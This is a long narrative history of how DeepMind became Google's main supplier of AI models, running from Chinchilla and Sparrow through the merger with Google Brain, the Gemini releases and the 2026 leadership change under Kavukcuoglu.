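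DeepMind published the finding, but it stated in Chinchilla's documentation that the model's main users were its own researchers and that it would not make the model publicly available. Hassabis has said that DeepMind's internal ethics board discussed whether even publishing the research was wrong, since it could help less careful companies build more powerful systems. The lab published it partly because others already knew about the effect.

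### Sparrow, a chatbot that stayed in the lab

In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, DeepMind described a chatbot called Sparrow. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, built it from Chinchilla as follows:

1. They gave Chinchilla a written example of a helpful conversation to imitate.
2. Paid participants compared several possible replies and picked the best. In a separate task, participants tried to trick the chatbot into breaking one of 23 rules, such as a ban on threats or on claiming to have feelings.
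3. The team used these judgements to train models that predicted which replies people would prefer and whether a reply broke a rule.
4. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the chatbot to do well on both predictions. The improved version went back to the participants, and the cycle repeated.

Sparrow could also search Google and display the passage it had relied on. When it answered factual questions with evidence, participants judged the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. When people tried to make it break its rules, it did so in 8% of conversations. Ordinary users would presumably have seen fewer violations, but failing to give a plausible, supported answer more than a fifth of the time was a serious problem for a company whose main business was answering questions.

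Geoffrey Irving, a lead researcher on Sparrow, told VentureBeat that DeepMind had not released it because it had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types". Asked about uses in products such as digital assistants, he said, "We're not close to there." He gave these reasons before ChatGPT existed, so they were not an excuse for falling behind it. Google DeepMind (2022) presented Sparrow as a research model that would eventually help make AGI safer.

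The lab's habits probably mattered too. In a 2023 interview quoted at length in 94040's *Google*, a former DeepMind researcher said that promotion depended on being first or last author of a paper, which encouraged speculative projects by two or three people. He said a project with 50 people was "unheard of" until shortly before he left, when language models changed this. The Gopher paper, with 80 authors, fits his account. But even DeepMind's large teams were research teams, not product teams, and it had no consumer service through which to release a chatbot.

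### Google Brain's Transformer and LaMDA

Google had a second set of language models, built in the United States. Researchers there had introduced the Transformer in 2017, and every model in the table above uses it. They had also built LaMDA, a conversational model that Google offered to a small number of people before ChatGPT appeared.

Google held LaMDA back for reasons similar to DeepMind's. 94040 reports that Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's founding product manager, recalled that executives feared embarrassing or dangerous answers. They also doubted that people would want a chatbot that often made things up. Bouchard, who writes about AI, adds that a chatbot might have taken business from Google Search. That is plausible, but Nemade's account is better evidence because he worked on LaMDA.

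DeepMind and Google Brain were therefore building similar systems for the same owner. Glaese and colleagues listed LaMDA among the systems closest to Sparrow. Both teams asked people to judge replies against individual rules, and both systems looked up information before answering. Sparrow used reinforcement learning and LaMDA did not, but such technical differences hardly required two separate laboratories.

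### The code red and Bard

ChatGPT impressed the public by explaining complicated ideas in plain language and suggested a new way to search for information. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, declared a "code red". ITPro's *Google "upends" internal teams to counter threat posed by ChatGPT* quotes a New York Times report that staff from research, trust and safety, and other departments had moved to work on AI products until Google's conference in May 2023. Bloomberg's sources, cited by The Decoder, said that within months Google had to add generative AI, which produces text or images, to every service with more than a billion users.

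A second New York Times article, republished by the Deccan Herald, described an internal presentation of Google's plans to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left their daily roles in 2019, returned to review the strategy. Google would prioritize accuracy in the search chatbot but accept a lower standard for other products, where it would try to limit harms such as hate speech without expecting to prevent them. This was a clear change from the caution that had kept LaMDA and Sparrow out of public use.

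DeepMind was not prominent in these first plans. The article mentions the lab only as a company that Google had bought in 2014, and most of the products it lists were tools for images, shopping, video and programming. In February 2023, however, Fulterer (2023) wrote in *Deepmind founder Demis Hassabis*, an interview for the Swiss newspaper *NZZ*, that it was now up to Hassabis and his staff to deliver Google's answer to ChatGPT.

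Hassabis told her that the public's enthusiasm had surprised him, since he knew such systems well and how often they gave wrong answers. As a researcher, he was a little disappointed that the best results came from the "brute force" of more computing power and data. But he said Google would build on that approach too, and might begin with a test version.

Google's first response to ChatGPT came from outside DeepMind. On 6 February 2023 it announced Bard, a chatbot running on LaMDA, and an advertisement for it contained a factual mistake. According to Ynetnews' *AI wars*, Bard opened on 21 March to people on a waiting list, mainly in the United States and Britain. The Information later reported that the Bard team had grown to several hundred people and that legal reviews of new features could be finished in a day. A feature that might once have taken three months to prepare could now take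 a week.

### One supply of chips, two labs

Bard's weak start made it harder to justify separate language-model projects. In *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a 2026 conversation published by The Transcript Desk, Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, described how the work was split before the merger. Oriol Vinyals was leading work on very general models at DeepMind, while Dean was helping to direct projects in the United States, including a series of language models called PaLM. Their best ideas and their chips were divided between the teams. On the podcast Latent Space, Dean said he wrote a short memo saying that "we were being stupid by fragmenting our resources".

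Chinchilla's rule gives a rough idea of how much a company loses by dividing its chips equally between two labs. Pooling the chips would double the compute budget for a single model. The best use of that budget would be to multiply both parameters and training tokens by √2, making the model about 40% larger and training it on about 40% more text than either lab could manage alone. This gain is useful but not enormous, so avoiding duplicated work by engineers and data teams was probably at least as strong a reason to merge.

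The joint project began before the merger, in early 2023 according to Vinyals. The Decoder's *"Gemini": Google and Deepmind develop GPT-4 competition* summarised a report at the time that the two labs had started work in recent weeks, after Bard failed to keep up with ChatGPT, and were using tens of thousands of TPUs. Ynetnews, drawing on the same reporting, described years of hostility between the labs, mostly over ethical oversight, which they set aside because a rival to OpenAI's newest model would need so much computing power. Dean gave his account three years later, as one of the leaders of a successful project, so these reports from 2023 make it more credible.

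### The merger of April 2023

Google announced the merger on 20 April 2023 and published messages to staff from both Pichai and Hassabis. The Brain team had until then been part of a larger division called Google Research. The messages set out these roles:

- Hassabis became chief executive of Google DeepMind.
- Dean became Google's chief scientist, working with both Google DeepMind and Google Research and reporting to Pichai.
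- Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind researcher, took charge of a new Scientific Board to oversee research. Zoubin Ghahramani, who had led Google Brain, would report to him.
- Eli Collins joined Hassabis's leadership team as vice-president of product.
- James Manyika took over the rest of Google Research, including its work on quantum computing, health and climate.

Neither message states whom Hassabis would report to, but Fortune (2025) describes Pichai as his boss. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that Dean would no longer manage large teams. The merger thus gave DeepMind's leaders more authority. Hassabis, who had spent years trying to reduce Google's control over his lab, now ran most of Google's work on advanced AI.

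Pichai wrote on Google's blog that the aim was to build more capable AI "more safely and responsibly". Hassabis would lead the development of Google's most capable general AI systems, and this research would "help power the next generation of our products and services". The first big project would be a series of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. This description fits Gemini, though Pichai did not name it.

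Hassabis began his letter, published by Google DeepMind (2023), with AGI and the lab's founding in 2010. He wrote that the merger would bring a future with AGI closer, and promised "AI breakthroughs and products across Google and Alphabet". He later recalled that the 2014 sale had let DeepMind avoid products and do pure research. But by April 2023 he was describing products as part of the lab's purpose, and he had a product executive on his leadership team.

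In February, more than two months before the merger, Alphabet announced that it would move DeepMind out of "Other Bets", the part of its accounts for businesses with less immediate impact, and into the group's corporate costs. It said it was making the change because other Alphabet businesses were using DeepMind's technology. The timing suggests that Alphabet had decided to bring DeepMind closer before it settled on the new structure.

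### Building the first Gemini

The largest teams were in London and California, eight hours apart, which Dean called "never a recipe for easy collaboration". Kavukcuoglu said that AI research used to be more academic, but that a model on this scale needed "a focused operation". Separate groups handled the data, computing infrastructure and other work for a single model. The name Gemini, Latin for twins, refers to the two labs.

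Google released Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in three sizes: Ultra, Pro and Nano. All three used the existing Transformer design. The main technical change was that Google trained them on text, images, audio and video together from the start. Developers had often built a text model first, then attached a separately trained image system. Joint training lets a model connect, for example, a diagram with a written question about it without first converting the diagram into a description.

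Google's technical report on the first Gemini models shows that DeepMind's earlier research was directly useful. The team used Chinchilla's method to decide how much text to train the largest models on. It trained the smaller ones on much more text than the method recommends because they had to run on little computing power. For Nano, which was small enough for a phone, it also used distillation, the kind of teacher-and-student training behind Parallel WaveNet. Vinyals and Dean had worked on distillation at Google Brain even earlier.

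Before the release, Sifted reported that Gemini would use some of the problem-solving techniques behind DeepMind's AlphaGo, which searched through possible moves before playing. The technical report describes models that predict tokens and were further trained on human feedback, but it does not describe a search of that kind in Gemini itself.

Google advertised a score of 90.0% for Ultra on MMLU, just above the 89.8% estimated for human experts. Google got this score by having Ultra produce 32 worked answers to each question and using the most common one when enough of them agreed. With the simpler method used for Chinchilla, Ultra scored 83.7%, behind the 86.4% that OpenAI had reported for GPT-4. So Google had roughly caught up with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released nine months earlier.

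Google added Pro to Bard on the day of the announcement. It put Nano in the Pixel 8 Pro phone, where the model summarised recordings and suggested replies to messages. Google was also testing Gemini in Search, and a week later it opened Pro to developers and cloud customers. Ultra was not ready for the public until early 2024.

### From improving products to supplying them

Most of DeepMind's earlier projects had improved systems that already worked. Without them, Google could have gone back to older methods and kept its services running, though somewhat less well or at greater expense.

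Bard started on LaMDA, moved to PaLM 2 in May 2023 and began using Gemini in December. After the merger, Google DeepMind was responsible for providing the language model the chatbot needed to work, and for replacing it whenever competitors released a better one. A late phone feature had done Google little harm, but a late model could now hold up several products at once, and customers could notice the delay by comparing Google's chatbot with its rivals.

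Earlier projects had usually started with product teams or DeepMind's researchers, but the demand now came from the top of the company. Pichai directly backed Gemini and announced its purpose himself. Google DeepMind could still argue about how to build the model, but it could not quietly drop the project as it had dropped its trading system.

This dependence was only beginning in December 2023. Search and advertising, which brought in most of Google's money, still ran mainly on older systems. But Vinyals recalled that when the Gemini project started, Google's products used many different machine-learning models, and the team already expected one powerful model to improve on much of what those models did. He now calls Gemini "the core engine of Google's intelligence". Hassabis has similarly called Google DeepMind the company's "engine room", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Google Gemini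 boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*.

Gemini's leaders also argue that products make the research better. Dean compared the model to Google Search, which engineers have long improved by studying where it fails users. Kavukcuoglu said that researchers cannot find out what people need if they build intelligence "in a black box". This is a reasonable argument for releasing models. It also links products to research more strongly than DeepMind's earlier work did, because people bring a general-purpose chatbot almost any kind of problem, while choosing the settings of a chiller taught DeepMind little about general intelligence.

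### The work that stopped or moved

Sparrow was the most visible project to be dropped. In March 2023 Axios' *AI leader says field's new territory is promising but risky* (2023) reported that Hassabis still expected to release the chatbot more widely that year, but the merger came the following month and Sparrow never became a public product. Google was already struggling to improve Bard and had little reason to launch a second chatbot. Some of Sparrow's ideas, including citing sources and learning from human feedback, were still useful for Gemini.

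Gemini also replaced the separate PaLM series. The effect on smaller projects is less clear, because researchers rarely announce that they have abandoned an idea. Fortune wrote in 2025 that the reorganised unit was focused "almost squarely" on the large models needed to keep up with OpenAI and others. That may describe its priorities, but scientific research continued. In his February 2023 interview, Hassabis still described work on nuclear fusion, mathematics and quantum chemistry.

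Alba and Love reported that Google's rush to release AI products had left workers demoralised, and that some accused the company of compromising on misinformation and other harms. Those complaints concerned Google as a whole and came from the days around the merger, so they are weak evidence of how DeepMind's own researchers felt once Gemini was under way. A former DeepMind engineer linked the company's old mission to its new product work, telling Sifted in 2023 that AGI was "going to be perhaps the world's most profitable product ever" and that Google could no longer be sure of building it first.

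## Product teams move into the lab, 2024–2025

At the end of 2023, Google DeepMind was responsible for building Gemini, and other parts of Google ran the products that used it. Over the next eighteen months, Google moved its remaining model developers, the Gemini app and its tools for outside programmers into the lab. It also gave one of the lab's leaders the additional job of getting the models into the rest of Google's products.

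### April 2024: one supplier of models

Some teams in Google Research kept building large models after the 2023 merger. On 18 April 2024 Pichai, in *Building for our AI future*, told staff that Google DeepMind would now do all of this work. He wanted the work that needed the most computing power in one place, and "single access points" for Google's product areas, the large divisions that run services such as Search and Android.

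Before 2023, a product manager who needed help with AI could go to either of two labs. Now Google DeepMind alone had to serve everyone at Google who wanted to build on a large model. Google Research kept quantum computing, basic work on algorithms and machine learning, and applied science.

Google Research's Responsible AI teams also moved to the lab, to be closer to the people building the models. This should help them catch problems during training, when fixing them is easier. It also put them in the same organisation as the people under pressure to release the next model. Other safety staff had gone to a central Trust and Safety team outside the lab, which gave Google some protection against the conflict between safety and release schedules.

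### October 2024: the Gemini app

On 17 October 2024 Pichai announced that the Gemini app team, led by Sissie Hsiao, would join Google DeepMind under Hassabis. The team came from Knowledge & Information, the division that also ran Search and advertising. The lab now had to release and maintain a public service. The Google Assistant teams for devices and the home went instead to the division that makes Android and Google's hardware.

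In *The AI opportunity*, Pichai (2024) justified the move by saying it would bring new models to the app sooner, get feedback to the researchers faster, and make post-training more efficient. Post-training is the stage after a model learns from its main body of data, when developers adjust how it follows instructions and answers questions. Much of what people like or dislike about a chatbot comes from this stage, so the app team and the researchers were already working on the same problem.

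DeepMind had earlier given up Streams, its hospital app, which gained little from being near AI researchers. But it was reasonable to move the Gemini app team into the lab, because the app depended on a model that the lab kept changing.

The move also meant that the head of Search no longer ran the chatbot most likely to take users away from Search. Pichai did not give this as a reason, but Hassabis later told Fortune that Google faced "a classic innovator's dilemma", in which a company hesitates to build something that could hurt its main business. He said it was better for Google to disrupt itself than to wait for someone else to do it.

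### January 2025: tools for programmers

AI Studio is a website where programmers try out Gemini models. The Gemini API lets their own software send requests to a model and receive answers. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads both products, announced on 9 January 2025 that the products and their teams were moving to Google DeepMind. He promised to "accelerate the research to developer pipeline" in his post, which appears in Neowin's *More teams are merging into Google DeepMind* (2025).

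Outside programmers now used the lab's own products. They needed reliable service and clear documentation, and they could switch to OpenAI or Anthropic if they didn't get them. Alphabet's executives had once told Hassabis that DeepMind could not be independent because Google was its only customer. That objection was now much weaker, although by then nobody was publicly discussing independence. Google Cloud continued to offer the models to larger companies through a separate service, Vertex AI.

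Pichai told investors in early 2025 that active users of AI Studio and the API had more than tripled since the start of the year, according to eWeek's *Google AI Talent Losses Raise Stakes for Gemini*. The transfer probably explains only part of that growth, because Google also released a much better model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, during those months. Kilpatrick called it the turning point in programmers' opinion of Gemini.

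### June 2025: a chief AI architect

By mid-2025 Google had strong models, but its product development had not kept pace, according to Albergotti (2025) in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*. Josh Woodward had already taken over leadership of the app in April. As head of Google Labs, he had overseen NotebookLM, a popular tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations.

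On 11 June Pichai made Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, Google's first chief AI architect. His task was to bring the models into Google's products faster and more smoothly. He had been doing some of this informally for months, meeting product leaders and telling them what future models would probably be able to do. Such advance notice helps product teams because they fall behind if they wait for a new model before they start designing.

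Kavukcuoglu remained chief technology officer and moved from London to California. He still reported to Hassabis in that role, but as chief AI architect he reported directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Pichai now had a senior person inside the lab who answered to him for Google's products, and Google DeepMind's duties reached well beyond the products it ran itself. Hassabis remained chief executive until the reorganisation of August 2026.

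### How the engine room works

Hassabis's "engine room" is an arrangement in which one lab supplies the same family of models to the whole company. In outline, it works like this:

1. The lab trains a large general model on text, images, audio and video. This is the expensive part.
2. Researchers adjust the model in post-training and make smaller versions that are faster and cheaper to run.
3. Product teams connect a suitable version to their service and add their own instructions, data and tools.
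4. Staff collect ratings, complaints and failures from users, and researchers use them to improve the next version.

Sharing one model across products saves a lot of money when training it costs much more than adapting it to each product. Suppose training a model costs 100 units and adapting it to a product costs 5. Six products would cost 130 units with a shared model (100 + 6 × 5) and 630 with separate models (6 × 105). The real ratio is not public, but frontier models are expensive enough that no single product team would want to pay for its own.

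The products use the model in different ways. In AI Mode, Google's conversational form of search, Gemini 3 can create a page layout or a small interactive simulation to suit a question. In Workspace, Google's office software, an agent built on the model can sort a Gmail inbox. Companies that build their own systems can buy access to the model through Google Cloud. Android phones can run very small versions offline. Google's researchers in on-device AI moved to the Android and hardware division in April 2024, so the lab does not do all of the adapting itself.

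The lab also shares the software around the model. An agent needs a program, often called a harness, to use tools and carry out a task in steps. One harness, Antigravity, came to serve several of Google's products, according to Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind's Logan Kilpatrick*.

Hassabis told Fortune that Google had almost had to rebuild its infrastructure so that a new model could quickly reach Search, YouTube and Chrome, and that getting this right took "a year, 18 months".

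In a June 2025 talk, published as AI Engineer's *A year of Gemini progress + what comes next* (2025), Kilpatrick gave an example of feedback returning to the lab. Programmers had complained about earlier versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and he announced an update that he thought fixed many of the problems. He also said that specialised research was improving the main model, and cited AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry, two systems that solve difficult mathematics problems. He did not say how much either contributed, so his claim is better evidence of the lab's intentions than of a large effect.

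The amount of text and other data passing through Google's models rose from 9.7 trillion tokens a month in spring 2024 to more than 480 trillion a year later. By May 2026 it was 3.2 quadrillion a month, according to Glitchwire. These figures show how heavily Google relied on the lab's models, but they are a poor measure of popularity because Search can generate AI summaries that nobody asked for, and newer models produce long chains of reasoning before they answer.

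### Nano Banana, from training to Google Photos

The image editor Nano Banana is a good example of a model passing through this system. Its name began as a code name someone came up with at two in the morning. Google's official name for it is Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, because the lab built it on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the Limitless podcast episode *Announcing Google's Secret New AI Model With The Person Who Built It*, Kilpatrick called Flash the "workhorse" model because it was fast and cheap enough for heavy use.

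Earlier image models could make an attractive picture of a person, but the face often changed when a user asked for a different pose or background. In Sequoia Capital's *How Google’s Nano Banana Achieved Breakthrough Character Consistency*, Nicole Brichtova and Hansa Srinivasan of the Nano Banana team discuss how they got the model to preserve a likeness from a single photo. They used high-quality training data and a base model that could take in long text and many images at once, which helps it refer back to the original photo and earlier instructions during a series of edits. The team also relied on careful human judgement, which is especially useful here because most of us notice immediately when a familiar face looks slightly wrong, while an automatic score may miss it.

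Nano Banana launched on 26 August 2025 in the Gemini app, and programmers could use it through AI Studio. Both products now belonged to Google DeepMind, so the lab could release the model there without waiting for another division. The rollout to Search began on 13 October, and Digital Camera World's *Nano Banana has generated 5 billion images in two months* reported that Google Photos would follow within weeks.

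It became popular very quickly. On 4 September, Woodward said that users had already edited more than 200 million images with it and that over 10 million people were new to the Gemini app (9to5Google, 2025). Google (2025) put the total at well over 500 million images by 12 September. The total reached 5 billion by mid-October, an average of nearly 150 million a day over the intervening month. A Reuters investigation published by bdnews24 (2025) reported 13 million first-time app users in four days of September.

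The app grew from 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to 650 million in November. The published numbers support only a modest direct effect from Nano Banana, which often gets much of the credit. Even if the 10 million and the 13 million were all different people, they would make up less than a tenth of the 250 million increase. But those counts cover only the first weeks, and they leave out people who returned to the app because of the editor or heard about it from friends.

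The app kept growing, to about 750 million monthly users at the end of 2025 and 900 million by May 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Both figures are Google's own. ChatGPT was still well ahead in December 2025, with 800 million weekly users, because a weekly count leaves out most people who open an app only once a month.

### Gemini 3

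Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025. Pichai wrote in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that this was the first time a new Gemini model had been in Search from its first day. It was also available immediately in the Gemini app, AI Studio, Vertex AI and Antigravity, then a new tool for writing software with agents. In Search, only paying subscribers got the model, and only in AI Mode. Even so, the launch is the best evidence that DeepMind had become faster at getting its models into Google's products.

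Artificial Analysis, an independent index that combines many tests, gave Gemini 3 Pro a score of 73 and ranked it first, according to VentureBeat (2025). Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 60, which left Google in ninth place. Gemini 3 Pro also came first on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had already led that ranking for more than six months. Google's recovery therefore looks sudden on Artificial Analysis but gradual on LMArena.

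Google DeepMind released the standard model first and held back Deep Think, a mode that spends longer on hard problems, for further safety evaluation. Deep Think scored 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, compared with 37.5% for the standard model. The lab could evidently still delay a strong product, at least when the standard model was ready to launch without it.

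In early December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT (Fortune, 2025). Google had declared its own three years earlier in response to ChatGPT. On the day Gemini 3 launched, Albergotti (2025) had noted in *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* that AI companies regularly overtake one another. Google's lead was brief, and by August 2026 Fortune (2026) was describing the company as playing catch-up again.

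### Pace and working hours

Hsiao told Wired that the race to build Google's chatbot had been "like sprinting a marathon", according to Quartz. She said Google had asked for "quality over speed, but fast". In February 2025 Sergey Brin, an influential Google co-founder who had returned to work on Gemini, recommended in a memo to its staff that they come to the office at least every weekday. He described 60 hours a week as the "sweet spot" for productivity, according to Fortune (2025).

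Madhavi Sewak, a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Wall Street Journal later that year that "everyone is working all the time" and that she saw no natural stopping point. PYMNTS's *100-Hour Workweeks Become the Norm for AI Teams*, which includes her comments, describes similar habits at other AI companies, so Google's ownership is probably not the main cause. An independent lab competing with OpenAI would have faced much the same pressure.

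None of these accounts includes a count of hours worked. They come from a few people, two of them senior, and staff who were content with a normal week had less reason to talk to reporters. But Hassabis agrees that the work is intense. He said in April 2026 that colleagues with careers of 20 or 30 years were calling it the most intense environment they had ever seen, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). He also works a second shift from about 10 p.m. to 4 a.m.

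### Hassabis's case for combining products and research

Hassabis said Google DeepMind had to go back to its "startup or entrepreneurial roots and be scrappier, be faster, ship things really quickly". He told Fortune that this also meant recovering the spirit of Google's "golden era" of 10 or 15 years earlier.

This is only partly right about DeepMind's own past. DeepMind had never shipped a product when Google bought it. The habit of releasing products quickly came more from Google, and perhaps from Hassabis's earlier career in video games. His biographer, Mallaby, told Axios that people had noticed Hassabis's scientific side but underestimated how competitive he was.

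Hassabis gives several reasons for thinking that commercial success helps research. The most direct is that it funds the work. He told Fortune that developing AlphaFold and giving it away was expensive, and that doing more such work "requires us to be successful also on the commercial side".

AlphaFold is an awkward example for this argument, because DeepMind developed it while losing hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and Google's existing businesses covered the losses. The argument is stronger for research that needs frontier models. When DeepMind developed AlphaFold, the whole lab cost less than £1 billion a year to run, whereas Alphabet's capital spending in 2025 was $91.4 billion. That sum covers data centres and equipment for the whole group, but no company would keep spending that much for long without expecting a return. If chatbots took enough users from Search, they would also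 threaten the profits that had supported the lab's science.

Like Gemini's other leaders, he values the feedback that products bring. But users can favor answers that flatter them or sound confident, so their approval is an imperfect measure of a model's intelligence. Google evidently knew about this problem, because it advertised Gemini 3 as less prone to flattery.

His remaining argument, about safety, is that banks, insurers and health companies will want guarantees about how an AI system behaves, so the market should reward the reliability that AGI will also need. He made this argument to Fortune. It is plausible for faults that customers can see, such as a model leaking a bank's data, but a bank has much less reason to pay for research on dangers that might appear only in far more capable systems.

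Hassabis said in January 2026 that he felt no "immediate pressure" to make "knee-jerk decisions" about advertising in the chatbot. OpenAI was then testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Google's wealth apparently gave the lab more time to make money from its users but did little to ease the pressure to release new models quickly.

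## Missed releases and a change of control, 2026

Google lost the lead it had gained with Gemini 3 when Anthropic and OpenAI released their next models, and for most of 2026 it had no model that matched theirs. It announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May, missed several release dates and never released it. In August Koray Kavukcuoglu, who was already responsible for getting Gemini into Google's products, took over running Google DeepMind from Hassabis. Google became competitive again in the autumn with a new family of models, Gemini 4.

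### The missing flagship

In April Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model well ahead of Google's. That month Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees at a town hall that Google DeepMind had to move faster. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters article based on seven sources, reports that Brin also spent months urging key staff to commit fully to Gemini.

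Brin holds no executive title, so he could not formally order any of this. But one source said he used his influence as a co-founder to steer resources towards areas such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

At Google's developer conference in May, Pichai promised the next major model for June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July. Writing in Fortune, Nolan (2026) counts three missed deadlines in all. According to Outlook Business, Alphabet's shares fell nearly 3% after Bloomberg reported in July that the model was months late. Google released several smaller Flash models in the meantime, but by August the best of them ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese lab, according to the head of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

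### Why Google fell behind in coding

Gemini's main weakness was coding. In *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) put Google's models about six months behind the best at coding, which was using most of the industry's computing power. The weakness also affected products for people who don't program. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, organises files and drafts documents using the same technology as Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

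One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the mistake dated from summer 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Two of Cai's sources said that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left coding short of resources. Four blamed Google's bureaucracy for slow releases. These explanations fit together fairly well. With too few chips for everything, Google DeepMind seems to have prioritized the products that its parent company was most worried about. If so, Google's existing business influenced the lab's priorities in a way that hurt both the lab and the business.

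In July, Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) cited half a dozen current and former employees who said that poor morale was contributing to the delays. The Next Web's *Google’s Gemini delay exposes a deeper problem* (2026) noted that Google disputed this. Morale probably did suffer, but it is hard to tell how much this caused the late releases and how much it resulted from them. The engineer who described the coding mistake had been working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and said that constant crunch time led to burnout. Brin had recommended 60-hour weeks in his February 2025 memo.

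### Who left, and why

In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, a co-leader of Gemini, left for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two more AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed Jumper. Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work from the start, announced on 5 August that they were leaving.

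Dean and Vinyals left to found Discovery Loop, a public benefit corporation that aims to speed up discoveries in machine learning, science and engineering. It plans to use an automated research system, first to improve its own AI designs, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). Google is a founding investor and will supply computing power, so it keeps a stake in research that Dean might otherwise have done at Google.

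The published explanations for Shazeer's and Jumper's moves come from other people. Employees told Nolan about aggressive offers from competitors, frustration at falling behind, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. A columnist for Fortune (2026) who had often interviewed Jumper doubted that money was his main motive and guessed that he saw better scientific opportunities at Anthropic. If that guess is right, it is worse news for Google, which can match a pay offer more easily than it can change what a lab works on. Google responded that people in technology change jobs all the time.

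Alex Turner, a member of the lab's AI safety team, resigned in June and said plainly that he was leaving over a contract with the American military.

### The Pentagon agreement and the staff union

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon run Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. According to Nolan, more than 580 people at Google, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. They were worried about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

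Some of the anger went back to February 2025, when Google dropped a public promise not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms. Google had made that promise in 2018 after protests over an earlier military contract. In May 2026 a group of DeepMind staff in London began trying to form a union, which Nolan describes as the first formal attempt to do so at a leading AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. In August the two sides were still arguing over which employees the union would represent.

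The dispute is partly about who decides how people may use the lab's models. The staff sent their letter to Pichai, and Turner had spent months lobbying inside the company and had tried to enlist Dean. Nolan mentions no appeal to an ethics board like the one reported at the time of the 2014 sale. That board's reported powers concerned AGI, so even if it still existed, Google could argue that Gemini was an ordinary product it was free to sell.

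An independent DeepMind might have signed the same contract, as OpenAI did. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon ordered the military to stop using Anthropic's products. DeepMind's researchers could object or resign, but Google made the final decision.

### Google Cloud and the shortage of chips

Google Cloud and the Gemini developers were also competing for Google's limited supply of TPUs. Renting a chip to a cloud customer earns money immediately, while the return from using it to train a model comes later and depends on whether the model is good and arrives on time. But Google Cloud also sells access to Gemini, so it would eventually suffer if the lab had too few chips to keep the model competitive.

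By the summer of 2026 the short-term case for renting out chips was strong. In July Alphabet reported that cloud revenue had risen 82%, while spending on data centres and equipment had pushed its free cash flow below zero for the first time since it went public in 2004. Pichai told analysts that Google would keep expanding its infrastructure to ease the shortage of TPUs for training and for its products. But new data centres take time to build, and until they opened, Google could give one group more chips only by giving another fewer.

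One of Cai's sources said that senior managers in the cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's promotion to reduce the tension. He was already the lab's main contact with Google Cloud before he moved to California, and people elsewhere in Google regarded him as more interested in commercial uses than Hassabis was. He has also kept his job as Google's chief AI architect, so he has to weigh the lab's claim on TPUs against those of the products he is supposed to help, whereas Hassabis could simply argue for the lab.

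SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, was premature in concluding in August that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had won the fight over computing power. Google has not published how it divides its chips, and the firm based its conclusion largely on the leadership change. SemiAnalysis also wrote that Gemini was finished, but Google released four new models that autumn, which would have been difficult for a lab short of chips.

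### The reorganisation of 5 August

Pichai and Hassabis announced the change in letters that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Hassabis handed over the lab's daily operations, became its chair and took the new post of chief scientist of Alphabet. He remained chief executive of Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) quotes him as wanting "time and space to focus on the big picture" because he felt AGI was close.

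According to ITPro's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis steps aside amid Google leadership shake-up*, Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could concentrate on the future of AGI, and that Hassabis had been "spending a lot of his time engaging externally".

Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He took charge of Gemini's development, the lab's frontier research, the Gemini app and the tools for programmers. Pichai did not appoint a new chief executive of Google DeepMind. Hassabis still advises Kavukcuoglu and the other leaders, but a Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu has the final say on major decisions.

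Dean's departure became public the same day. Google said the two moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Alphabet's shares fell 4% on the news.

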